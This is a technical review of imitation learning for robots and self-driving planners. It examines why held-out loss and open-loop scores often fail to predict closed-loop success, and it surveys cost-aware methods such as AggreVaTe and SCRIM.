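Cowling trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The four were ACT, a regression policy with absolute loss; Diffusion Policy; and SmolVLA and π0.5, two flow policies that start from pretrained networks. He trained each on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, then ran 82 of the trained policies on the robot, for 930 rollouts in all. He also computed each policy's action error, the average distance between its actions and the demonstrator's on 25 held-out demonstrations.

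The table gives rank correlations between action error and success. A value of −1 means that the policy with the lower error always succeeds more often, 0 means no relation, and +1 means the reverse of −1. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings without the demonstrator's pause at the start.

| Policy | All policies of this kind | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among policies with equally many demonstrations |
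|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The encouraging correlations in the first column, especially for ACT, may largely come from differences in the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two would be correlated even if the error contained no other information. The second column estimates the correlation that this effect alone would produce, assuming that policies of the same kind with the same number of demonstrations are equally likely to succeed. These estimates are close to the first column in every row. In the third column, where the number of demonstrations is fixed, no correlation is distinguishable from zero.

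Chance explains some of this. Most policies had only ten rollouts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and small real differences would be hard to detect. But some differences were large. Four SmolVLA policies, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, had action errors that differed by about 1%, yet they moved the arm at all in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

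Error was a misleading way to compare different kinds of policy. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90, so policies with higher errors tended to succeed more often. Diffusion Policy with the pause left in had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

Five points are a small sample, and the errors aren't fully comparable. Cowling measured each policy's error over the number of steps it executes before taking a new observation, which is 100 for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. This puts ACT at a disadvantage, because actions further ahead are harder to predict. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both execute 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

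Error on the training demonstrations would be an even worse guide. A policy trained on 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly and still fail at the task. For ACT, the loss on those 12 demonstrations had a correlation of +0.86 with success, meaning that higher loss tended to go with more success.

### A failure that no demonstration contains

The gap between SmolVLA and π0.5 comes almost entirely from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts across the study and in none of π0.5's. With 200 training demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the rollouts in which the arm moved, and π0.5 in 73%. SmolVLA's action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm moved (−0.18), but strongly with the success rate among rollouts in which it did (−0.81).

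Held-out demonstrations can't expose this failure, because the demonstrator always started moving. A policy that never starts can even have a lower held-out loss than one that does. Suppose a demonstration has 535 frames, about the average in Cowling's held-out set, and the demonstrator waits for the first 30, which is one second. In 29 of those frames the right action is to keep still, and in the last it is to move. A policy that keeps still whenever the arm is at rest, and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly, never moves in a rollout, but its 0-1 loss on this demonstration is 1/535, or about 0.002.

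Diffusion Policy failed to start in 96% of rollouts when the recordings included the pause. For policies trained on the same demonstrations with and without the pause, removing it raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. The held-out error got slightly worse, but the two sets of recordings contain different frames, so their errors are not directly comparable.

The pause probably explains only part of the failure to start. Diffusion Policy samples its actions at random and plans 24 steps at a time. If it had learned exactly how often people start moving during a one-second pause, about 80% of its plans from the rest position would include some movement. The room was also dimmer during the rollouts than during the recordings, and in brighter light the same policies started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Held-out demonstrations recorded under the training lights can't reveal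 the effect of dimmer light either. These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, so other robots may fail to start much less often.

### Success can rise while held-out loss rises

Cowling cites an earlier example of the mismatch between loss and success. In the 2021 robomimic study, Mandlekar and colleagues found that the policy with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best policy saved during training.

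For diffusion and flow policies, held-out loss can rise without the action error rising, partly because the loss measures how well the network removes noise from actions, averaged over all noise levels, rather than the error of the final action. Cowling computed the loss and the action error at ten points in each of 70 training runs. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the average held-out loss was lowest at the first of these points, whatever the number of demonstrations, and then rose two- to fivefold. The action error stayed about level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% with many.

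Cowling's explanation is that a network trained for a long time on the same demonstrations learns to pull any noisy input strongly towards actions it has seen. The correct action in a held-out demonstration is not among them, so at many noise levels the network pulls strongly towards a wrong action, and the average loss rises. However, the policy's final action resembles a training action that suits the situation increasingly well. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs after a tenth of its planned length, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

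Cowling ran only the final policies on the robot, so his study can't show whether success rose during training. Park and Levine checked this in OCBench, their set of simulated robot tasks with a scripted demonstrator. On two tasks, success generally held steady or rose as training continued, even though the held-out loss kept climbing. The policy with the lowest held-out loss performed much worse than the final one.

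Park and Levine also found that more data can make a policy worse. On one task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly worse than policies trained on 10,000, and on another, policies trained on 30,000 did worse than those trained on 10,000. Researchers who had earlier reported this effect in driving and robotics suspected that their larger datasets contained a different mix of situations. That explanation doesn't work for OCBench, because the same program produced the datasets of both sizes and Park and Levine averaged over four independently drawn datasets of each size.

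They considered three other explanations:

- The flow loss may be the wrong measure. Squared action error did follow success more closely, but success went on rising after the action error had levelled off. Action error didn't fully explain why more data hurt, either.
- The network may be too small for the larger dataset. A network four times as large, with 540 million parameters, still did worse with more data.
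- Memorising may help the policy stay close to recorded states. A policy that follows the most similar demonstration closely may drift less than one that blends many demonstrations.

The third explanation is the only one that wasn't ruled out, but Park and Levine's evidence for it is indirect, and they don't consider the matter settled.

### Copying the previous action

In OCBench, Park and Levine gave policies the previous 24 observations as well as the current one. The extra information lowered both the loss and the action error, but it could also lower success. Each policy trained on a constant supply of new demonstrations, so overfitting can't explain the lower success.

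One possible mechanism is what de Haan and colleagues called causal confusion in 2019, as in the car that never moves because its policy repeats its last action. A dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes can cause the same problem. On recordings, a policy can predict braking from the light while ignoring pedestrians. In a rollout, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light never starts braking. In 2020, Wen and colleagues studied the problem in policies whose input includes past observations, which reveal the expert's recent actions.

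The problem can be worse when the expert has information the learner lacks. Suppose a driver brakes for 10 of 100 steps because of a pedestrian who is outside the camera's view. A policy that receives only the current image never predicts braking, so its 0-1 loss is 0.10. Another policy also receives the car's recent changes in speed and repeats the driver's previous action. It is wrong only when the braking begins and when it ends, so its loss is 0.02. In a rollout, neither policy brakes and both hit the pedestrian. Adding the history cuts the loss by 80% without changing the task cost.

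Moving the camera so that it shows the pedestrian wouldn't necessarily help. A policy that repeats the last action is already right at 98 of every 100 steps, so the pedestrian's position can improve the loss at only the other two. A network that sees both the pedestrian and the car's speed may learn to rely mostly on the speed.

Park and Levine don't know whether copying explains their result. A policy with a longer history also has many more possible inputs, so it may simply be more likely to receive a combination that wasn't in its training data.

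A driving planner can score well on recorded data without seeing the road. Many planners predict the car's path over the next few seconds, and researchers compare it with the human driver's path in nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that used the car's past path and speed but no camera images. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of camera-based planners. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that camera-based planners also rely mainly on the car's own speed and motion when given that information. The paper attributes this to the relatively simple driving in nuScenes.

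### Measuring errors away from the expert's path

If a policy fails in states the expert never visits, it makes sense to measure its errors in such states. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering policies for CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved each at several points in training. They then compared held-out error with the share of trips the policies completed in an unfamiliar town. These are the strengths of the correlation between squared error and success, among the half of the policies with the lowest errors:

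| Held-out recordings | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|
| Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with noise added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |

The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so they show roughly what the policy would see if the car had turned away from its path. The noise has a similar effect, as in DART.

Two of the policies had similar errors on the ordinary recordings. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Their steering predictions looked similar over time, except that the first policy made one large error in a turn. Because that error was brief, it barely affects an average.

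Codevilla and colleagues also looked for better measures that need only the forward camera. Absolute error had a correlation of 0.61 with success, and a measure that checked only whether the policy steered left, right or straight had a correlation of 0.65. Weighting errors by the car's speed gave no improvement, although a mistake at high speed takes the car further off course.

Absolute loss also worked better as the training loss. In their comparison, a policy trained with squared loss completed 84% of trips in the familiar town and 20% in the unfamiliar one, while a policy trained with absolute loss completed 96% and 52%. The policy trained with absolute loss had the higher squared error in the familiar town (0.0012 against 0.0010), so a designer who chose by squared error there would have picked the worse policy. Each success rate comes from only 25 trips, but the difference in the unfamiliar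 town is large.

The improved measures worked less well in harder traffic. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 driving models on longer CARLA routes, using a driving score that counted collisions and traffic violations as well as completed distance. Checking for left, right or straight now had a correlation of only 0.22 with that score. Their own measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is unsure, which they detect by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much its prediction changes. Its correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. They also tuned how the measure combines several kinds of error, which may explain some of the gain.

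The most direct approach is to measure error on the states the learner reaches, which requires rollouts and an interactive expert. Park and Levine did this for policies that differed only in the scale of their inputs. They multiplied some position readings by 10 or by 0.1, which removes no information. The policies had almost the same held-out losses and action errors, but their success rates differed greatly. At each state a policy reached, they asked the scripted demonstrator for a new plan and compared its action with the policy's. On the task where they tried this, error on learner states matched success better than held-out error did. They are fairly confident that the rescaled policies behave alike on the demonstrations but generalise differently to new states. This measure is still imperfect because the demonstrator might reasonably have chosen another plan.

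### Driving scores with and without feedback

Driving researchers call a test open-loop if the policy's actions don't affect what it sees next, as with held-out loss, and closed-loop if they do, as in a rollout. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners both ways on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. The open-loop score measures how close the planned path is to the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

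| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP, learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM, fixed rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, fixed rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, both | 84 | 92 |

Apart from PDM-Hybrid, the planners that best predicted the human's path drove worst. IDM follows the middle of a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. It may choose a different lane from the human driver, which greatly lowers its open-loop score but doesn't make it less safe. PDM-Open chooses the human's lane, but its small errors accumulate in the simulation, and in one example it drives off the road. Copying also appears here. When Dauner and colleagues gave a version of PDM-Open without route information two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and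 its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38.

The open-loop score can be a poor measure of driving. PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and adds learned corrections after that. The corrections double the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but don't change how the car drives, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan.

The other cars in these closed-loop tests follow the same rules as IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, warns that this may give IDM an unfair advantage. But IDM also beats PDM-Open, 76 to 50, when the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

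An open-loop test can predict closed-loop driving better if it scores a plan's consequences instead of its distance from the human's path. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, simulates each plan for four seconds and checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results with scores from a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score over seven planners, too weak to distinguish from zero. The NAVSIM score had a correlation of +0.90 over eight planners.

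Eight planners with different networks and sensors are a small sample, and there are exceptions. One exception, SafeDrive, had the best record of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, because the CARLA benchmark penalises cars that drive too slowly. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds has little effect, but a car that does so for a whole route may miss a green light and run out of time.

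Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, found a much larger gap when they tested one basic skill, turning at a junction. Here are the NAVSIM scores of four recent models, with the share of turns they completed in three realistic closed-loop simulators:

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
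| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On NAVSIM's own turns, 86 to 95% of these models' plans succeed, even under a stricter rule. The model with the lowest NAVSIM score, garage, completes the most turns in two of the three simulators. Models tend to do best on the benchmark their developers used, which probably explains part of the variation between columns. Still, every model is far below the human driver in all three simulators.

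NAVSIM tests plans only in or near states that the human driver reached. The models usually plan turns well from such states. Inside AlpaSim's junctions, garage's plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2 to 3% of frames when it planned from the recorded positions, and in 12% when it drove by itself.

Gao and colleagues then turned the simulated car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction. When the rotation was towards the side on which a model was weak, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Rotating each plan to correct the car's heading prevented failure in about half of the turns that models had failed without intervention, although the typical correction was less than 2 degrees.

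They also retrained a small part of a lane-keeping model. Training on recorded drives raised its success rate on AlpaSim's turns from 19% to 51%, and DAgger in the simulator raised it to 76%. When they left out the examples from states the model itself had reached, success fell by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

### When loss and success improve together

Some studies find a close relation between held-out error and success. *WorldToken* (2026) compares 50 policies on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, and reports a rank correlation of −0.98, which is stronger than any in Cowling's study. But the paper warns against using the error to rank policies of similar quality and recommends repeated rollouts.

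*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report on Waymo's driving models, kept the network design and loss function the same and varied the computing power used for training. As it increased, both the held-out loss and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation fell. The report argues that earlier studies found little relation between the two because they compared models that differed in many ways at once.

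This fits Cowling's results for policies of a single kind. But the number of demonstrations accounted for the whole correlation in those results, and computing power could do the same here. A designer who knows that a model was trained with ten times the computing power already expects it to have a lower loss and drive better. A harder test would compare two models trained with equal resources and check whether the one with the lower loss drives better.

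Waymo's definition of failure also makes agreement more likely. A run counts as a failure if the car collides or gets much further or much less far than the human driver did, so the closed-loop measure partly reflects how well the car imitates the human. Before the comparison, the researchers also adjusted each model in simulation so that all drove about equally assertively, which removes one of the differences that open-loop tests tend to miss.

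Even among policies of the same design, the one with the lower held-out loss isn't always better. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) finds that a planner's open-loop error keeps falling predictably with more data, but its closed-loop performance doesn't improve indefinitely.

### Language models

Language models can also improve while their held-out loss gets worse. Park and Levine cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained language models on human demonstrations of following instructions. The held-out loss began to rise after one pass through the demonstrations, but people preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

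The loss can also mislead when a model is allowed to try a problem many times, as with a proof that a computer can check. Suppose each question has one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 0.99 on 90% of questions and one in a billion on the rest.

| | Average log loss | Success with one try | Success with 100 tries |
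|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 5% | 99% |
| Model B | 2.1 | 89% | 90% |

B has the lower loss and is the better choice for one try, but A is better for 100. If B's probability on the hard questions fell from one in a billion to one in 10¹⁵, its loss would rise to 3.5, above A's. B's success rates would stay the same, because both probabilities are far too small to matter in 100 tries.

In 2025, Chen, Huang and colleagues proposed a measure called coverage, which depends on how often a model gives a good answer far too little probability, for example less than a hundredth of what it should. At that threshold, A covers every question and B covers 90%, close to their success rates with 100 tries. The group's coverage principle is that next-word prediction tends to produce models with good coverage, even when the log loss over long texts is still high. So training on log loss can work well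 even though the loss is a poor way to choose between the resulting models.

### What held-out loss is good for

Cowling recommends held-out error for finding broken training runs and mistakes in the data, and for checking whether a policy is still learning. For diffusion and flow policies, that last check should use the error of the final action, because their held-out loss rises from the start. Among his policies, only Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving when training ended.

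Stopping training when the action error levels off may still be too early. In OCBench, success kept rising after that point, and Cowling mentions an informal experiment in which ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its held-out loss hardly changed. It is safer to save several policies after the error levels off and compare them in rollouts.

Cowling advises using rollouts rather than held-out error to choose between kinds of policy, between random seeds or between policies that have finished learning. He suggests counting runs that never start separately from other failures, because held-out error predicted SmolVLA's success well once the arm had moved. To test without a robot whether a policy will start, he proposes showing it the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, with the arm still at rest, and checking whether its planned actions would move the arm within a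 second.

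## Can errors be weighted by what they cost?

Like NAVSIM's score, a training loss can reflect the consequences of an action if the designer knows something about the task cost. The ideal weights come from the performance difference lemma. Let

A(s, a) = Q^π*(s, a) − Q^π*(s, π*(s))

be the amount that action a adds to the task cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. By the lemma's first form, these charges add up, over an average rollout of the learned policy, to exactly J(π) − J(π*). In the bridge example, the total charge is 0 for policy A and 1 for policy B, matching their task costs.

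### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell introduced AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, which estimates these charges by experiment. Like DAgger, it works in rounds:

1. Pick a random step t and run the current policy until just before it. In the first round, the expert does this part.
2. At step t, try an action, for example one drawn at random.
3. Let the expert finish the run, and record the total cost from step t onward.
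4. After a batch of such runs, add the records to those from earlier rounds and train a new policy to choose actions with low recorded costs.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The recorded cost estimates Q^π*(s, a). Q^π*(s, a) differs from the charge A(s, a) by the same amount for every action, so minimising either gives the same policy.

Step 4 is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each action has its own cost, unlike ordinary classification, which counts every wrong answer as one error. Since a run reveals the cost of only one action, Ross and Bagnell suggest training a regression model to predict the cost of any action in any state. The policy then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

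With unlimited runs per round, and leaving out a term that vanishes as the rounds accumulate, the guarantee is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret).

Here ε_class measures how well the available policies suit the task. It is the average extra cost-to-go of the single policy that does best on all the states collected, compared with taking the action with the lowest cost-to-go in each state. ε_regret is the average regret, as in DAgger's analysis, but measured in cost-to-go.

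DAgger's bound, uT(ε_N + γ_N), has the same structure, but it counts disagreements and multiplies them by the recoverability u. On the cliff road, T and u are both 100. Suppose there is no regret and the best available policy disagrees with the expert at one harmless step in 100. DAgger's bound then allows an extra cost of 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, while AggreVaTe's bound is 0 because a harmless disagreement adds nothing to ε_class.

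This advantage depends on accurate cost estimates. When a regression model predicts the costs and the learner tries actions uniformly at random, the bound becomes 2√|A| T √(ε_class + ε_regret), where |A| is the number of actions and both errors now refer to the squared error of the predicted costs. With two actions and T = 100, a combined error of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 2.8, which is uninformative for a robot whose worst possible cost is 1.

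AggreVaTe also needs more from the expert than DAgger does. The expert has to take control in the middle of a run, sometimes just after a bad action, and the designer has to observe the cost. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* notes that it is unclear how to estimate the expert's cost-to-go directly if the learner can't observe rewards. Each AggreVaTe run produces only one training example. In 1,000 runs of the robot's 100-step route, DAgger collects 1,000 expert answers at the bridge, while AggreVaTe tries an action there about 10 times, and some of those trials end in a fall. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first and refining it with AggreVaTe. These demands matter less when the expert is a program that can quickly calculate its own cost-to-go, as in some language-processing tasks.

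### When the expert's costs are too optimistic

The expert's cost-to-go measures the cost that follows if the expert takes over, but in use the learner has to continue by itself. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can take either a short road with cliffs on both sides or a longer, safe road. The expert takes the short road. Every policy available to the learner would drive off the short road, but some could drive the long one.

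Suppose the short road costs the expert 10, the long road costs 15, and a fall costs 100. At the fork, AggreVaTe assigns a loss of 5 to choosing the long road. If earlier policies took the short road, the training data also contains states between the cliffs, where every available policy makes a fatal mistake. That mistake adds the same loss to every policy, including those that would never reach these states. The policies' losses then differ only by their choice at the fork, so training selects one that takes the short road and falls. The lemma would rank the policies correctly if training evaluated each one on the states it reaches itself, but AggreVaTe compares them on states that earlier policies reached.

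Ross and Bagnell also propose the reverse, where the expert drives to step t and the learner finishes the run. The recorded cost at the fork then includes the learner's own fall. But the expert's runs contain no states on the long road, so the learner may not learn to drive it. For the same reason, the guarantee weakens as the expert's states become less like those of the policy the designer hopes to find.

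### Doing better than the expert

AggreVaTe can improve on an expert who makes mistakes. Suppose the expert is a driver who always stops for three seconds at a junction where the car has right of way, and each second costs 1. Behaviour cloning copies the stop. AggreVaTe tries driving on, records a cost 3 lower than that of stopping, and trains the policy to drive on.

The improvement is limited because the expert finishes every run. If a shortcut needs two turns that the expert never makes, the expert may go back after the first, and the recorded cost will show only the wasted time. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) describes AggreVaTe as one approximate step of policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves a policy using that policy's own cost-to-go.

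Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, adapted the method to neural networks. For discrete actions, the loss is the average over learner states of

Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π*(s, a),

so gradient descent moves probability from expensive actions to cheap ones. Each update uses only the latest rollouts, so the method doesn't need to store earlier data. Subtracting the expert's average cost in each state makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

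The experts in the robot simulations were networks trained by reinforcement learning. The best policy found during training scored 25% higher than the expert at balancing a pole on a cart, 5.8% higher at swinging up a two-link arm and 5.4% higher at walking. On a hopping task it reached 97% of the expert's score. On a separate task, working out the structure of handwritten algebra from images, AggreVaTeD scored 92%, compared with 81% for supervised learning with the same type of network and 26% for reinforcement learning from scratch.

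Sun and colleagues also construct a task in which knowing the expert's costs greatly reduces exploration. The learner walks down a tree with 20 levels, turning left or right at each junction, and incurs a cost at one of 524,288 possible ends. If the learner knows the expert's exact cost-to-go for both turns, it can rule out half the tree at the first junction, half of the rest at the second, and so on. This works because the learner can follow the expert's best route. In the maze from Li's lower bound, the expert's costs hardly helped because no available policy could do what the expert did at the doors.

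Random noise in the cost estimates slows learning in the tree but doesn't prevent it if the estimates are right on average. A systematic error is more harmful. If the estimated cost of a dangerous action is always too low, gradient descent will increase that action's probability. The guarantees also assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so the theory doesn't cover the robot results.

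### Later rounds can produce worse policies

Like DAgger's guarantee, AggreVaTe's doesn't necessarily cover the last policy. Cheng and Boots use a two-step task to show how the policies can get steadily worse. The state starts at 0, and the first action x moves it to 10x. The cost is the squared difference between the new state and the second action. The expert always chooses an action equal to the state, so its cost is 0. The learner has to use the same x at both steps, so its cost is (10x − x)² = 81x², which is 0 when x = 0.

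Suppose the first policy uses x = 1. It reaches the state 10, where the right action is 10. Any first action looks equally good, because the expert would match whatever state followed. The second policy therefore uses x = 10 and reaches the state 100. The third uses 55, the average of the two right actions, 10 and 100, and the fourth uses 220. The task costs of the four policies are 81, 8,100, 245,025 and about 3.9 million. If an action x moved the state to 0.5x instead, the successive values of x would be 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching the perfect policy.

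In general, whether the policies converge depends on a constant θ, which is 10 in the first version of the task and 0.5 in the second. It is the ratio of how strongly a change of policy alters the training problem to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If θ is below 1, the policies converge, and the part of the last policy's error that comes from the updates shrinks at least as fast as N^(2(θ−1)) over N rounds. If θ is above 1, the policies may diverge. The same is true of DAgger, which is a special case of AggreVaTe where the task cost is the distance from the expert's action.

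One remedy is to let the expert act on a fixed share of steps during data collection. But the share that guarantees stability is (1 − 1/θ)^(1/T), which is 99.9% for θ = 10 and T = 100. Cheng and Boots consider it more promising to add a penalty for disagreeing with the expert on expert states. With a weight above θ − 1, this penalty makes the last policy converge and weakens the bound only by a constant factor.

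### Searching for small errors that cause failure

AggreVaTe needs an expert who can finish a run. Ciftci and colleagues estimate which moments matter without one. Their method, SCRIM, short for State Criticality Measure, calls a state critical if a small error there can make failure much more likely:

criticality(s) = max over small δ of [ F(s, π*(s) + δ) − F(s, π*(s)) ].

F(s, a) is a score that rises with the chance of failure after action a, and δ is an error no larger than a chosen limit. The method has three stages:

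1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning and freeze it.
2. Train an adversary, by reinforcement learning, to add small errors to the policy's actions so that it fails. A second network, the critic, learns F from which runs succeed.
3. Compute the criticality of each demonstration state, and train a new policy with more weight on the critical states.

The weights vary fairly little across states. On a simulated cube-stacking task, a state with criticality one standard deviation above average received about 1.7 times the weight of a state with average criticality.

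Ciftci and colleagues justify the weighting with the second form of the performance difference lemma, which uses expert states and the learner's cost-to-go. If the task is smooth and the expert's action is better than any nearby action, the extra task cost is at most proportional to the average of criticality times squared error, plus small terms. This bound applies to an exact criticality score, not to the one the networks learn.

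The narrow bridge shows what the weights do, although it isn't smooth. With a limit of 0.05 metres, an error can cause a fall only on the bridge. A loss that counts only the bridge is 0 for the policy that is off by 0.5 metres on open ground, and higher for both policies that are off by 0.05 metres on the bridge. With a limit of 0.03 metres, no error can cause a fall, so the method finds no critical states. To choose the limit, Ciftci and colleagues add random errors of different sizes and look for a size that lowers the success rate without reducing it to zero.

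An adversary that is too strong causes a different problem, because the critic's score assumes that the adversary will keep interfering for the rest of the run. Suppose the route has two bridges and the adversary can always cause a fall at the second. Failure is then certain whether or not the robot missteps at the first bridge, so the first bridge has a criticality of 0.

### SCRIM in simulation and on a robot

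Ciftci and colleagues compared SCRIM with uniform weights and four other ways of choosing weights. These are the success rates over 100 rollouts per task:

| Weight | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Closeness to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Smallness of the expert's action | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
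| Variance of value over random actions | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| Best value minus average value | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

The large gains over uniform weights on cube stacking and hammering are unlikely to be due to chance in the rollouts, but the 8-point gain on the faucet task could be. SCRIM didn't help with peg insertion, where the original policy was already fairly accurate in critical states. Reweighting also can't teach a recovery that no demonstration contains.

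They then fine-tuned the robot model π0.5 on two real-world tasks. Training the adversary took 50 rollouts for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. SCRIM raised the number of successes in 25 rollouts from 14 to 19 on stacking and from 14 to 22 on hanging. The hanging result is stronger evidence than the stacking result, which could easily be chance.

SCRIM needs a success signal and a place where failures are acceptable. A simulator may be enough. When Ciftci and colleagues reconstructed the cube-stacking task in simulation and trained the adversary there, the scores correlated with those from the real robot. The new weights raised success from 40% to 66% in the simulator, but the researchers didn't test that policy on the robot.

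A poorly trained critic can make the scores useless. To test the scores, Ciftci and colleagues let the adversary interfere only at the highest-scoring steps of simulated runs. The success rate fell by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 when the adversary interfered at the same number of random steps. When they repeated the test with networks saved halfway through training, the scores still worked for hammering but did no better than random choice on the other three tasks.

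### Worst-case, average-case and advantage weights

SCRIM's weights reflect the worst small error, while the variance baseline averages over all possible actions. Suppose that in one state half of all actions cause failure, but none of them is close to the expert's. In another state only 1% of actions cause failure, but they are all very close to the expert's. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 in the first state and about 0.01 in the second, although a nearly accurate policy is in danger only in the second. Averaging over all actions also requires good value estimates for actions that no sensible policy would take.

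The worst case can overstate the harm an error does. When Ciftci and colleagues replaced the adversary's errors with random ones of up to the same size, at the same high-scoring steps, success fell by at most 3 points. Only errors in particular directions do much harm, so if a cloned policy rarely errs in those directions, extra accuracy at those steps will help little.

Advantage-weighted cloning is designed for demonstrations of mixed quality. It gives more weight to recorded actions that seem to have led to better results than usual. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a network to predict progress on a robot task and uses the change in predicted progress during an action chunk, r, to set the chunk's weight:

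weight = (r − μ + 2σ)/(4σ), limited to between 0 and 1,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the data. A chunk with average progress has a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations below average has a weight of 0.

These weights depend on how good the recorded action was rather than how much harm a different action would do. If the expert always acts well, every recorded action has the same advantage, so the robot's bridge gets no extra weight. Progress weights can even be higher at less critical moments. A gripper may make little visible progress while it lines up with a hammer, so this phase could receive a low weight, although SCRIM rated it the most critical part of the task.

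*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tested advantage weights with an unreliable teacher, a general model that reads images and text. A small policy queried the teacher when its uncertainty was high and cloned the teacher's actions with weight exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage, here measured in rewards, and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, an action with an advantage of +1 gets about seven times the weight of one with −1. But before the learner has seen any successes, the critic's advantage estimates can't separate good advice from bad. Across six environments, the weights gave no consistent improvement over cloning all the advice equally, though performance collapsed when cloning was removed.

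### Decisions with a known price

In some planning problems, a program can calculate the cost of a decision exactly. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) reviews methods for tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning patients to doctors. A model may predict unknown quantities, such as travel times, which a solver then uses to choose a decision. The regret loss is the cost of that decision minus the cost of the expert's decision, both calculated with the true quantities.

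Suppose route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 40. One model predicts 50 and 60 minutes, and another predicts 36 and 35. The first has an average squared error of 400 but leads to choosing A, so its regret is 0. The second has an average squared error of 30.5 but leads to choosing B, so its regret is 10 minutes.

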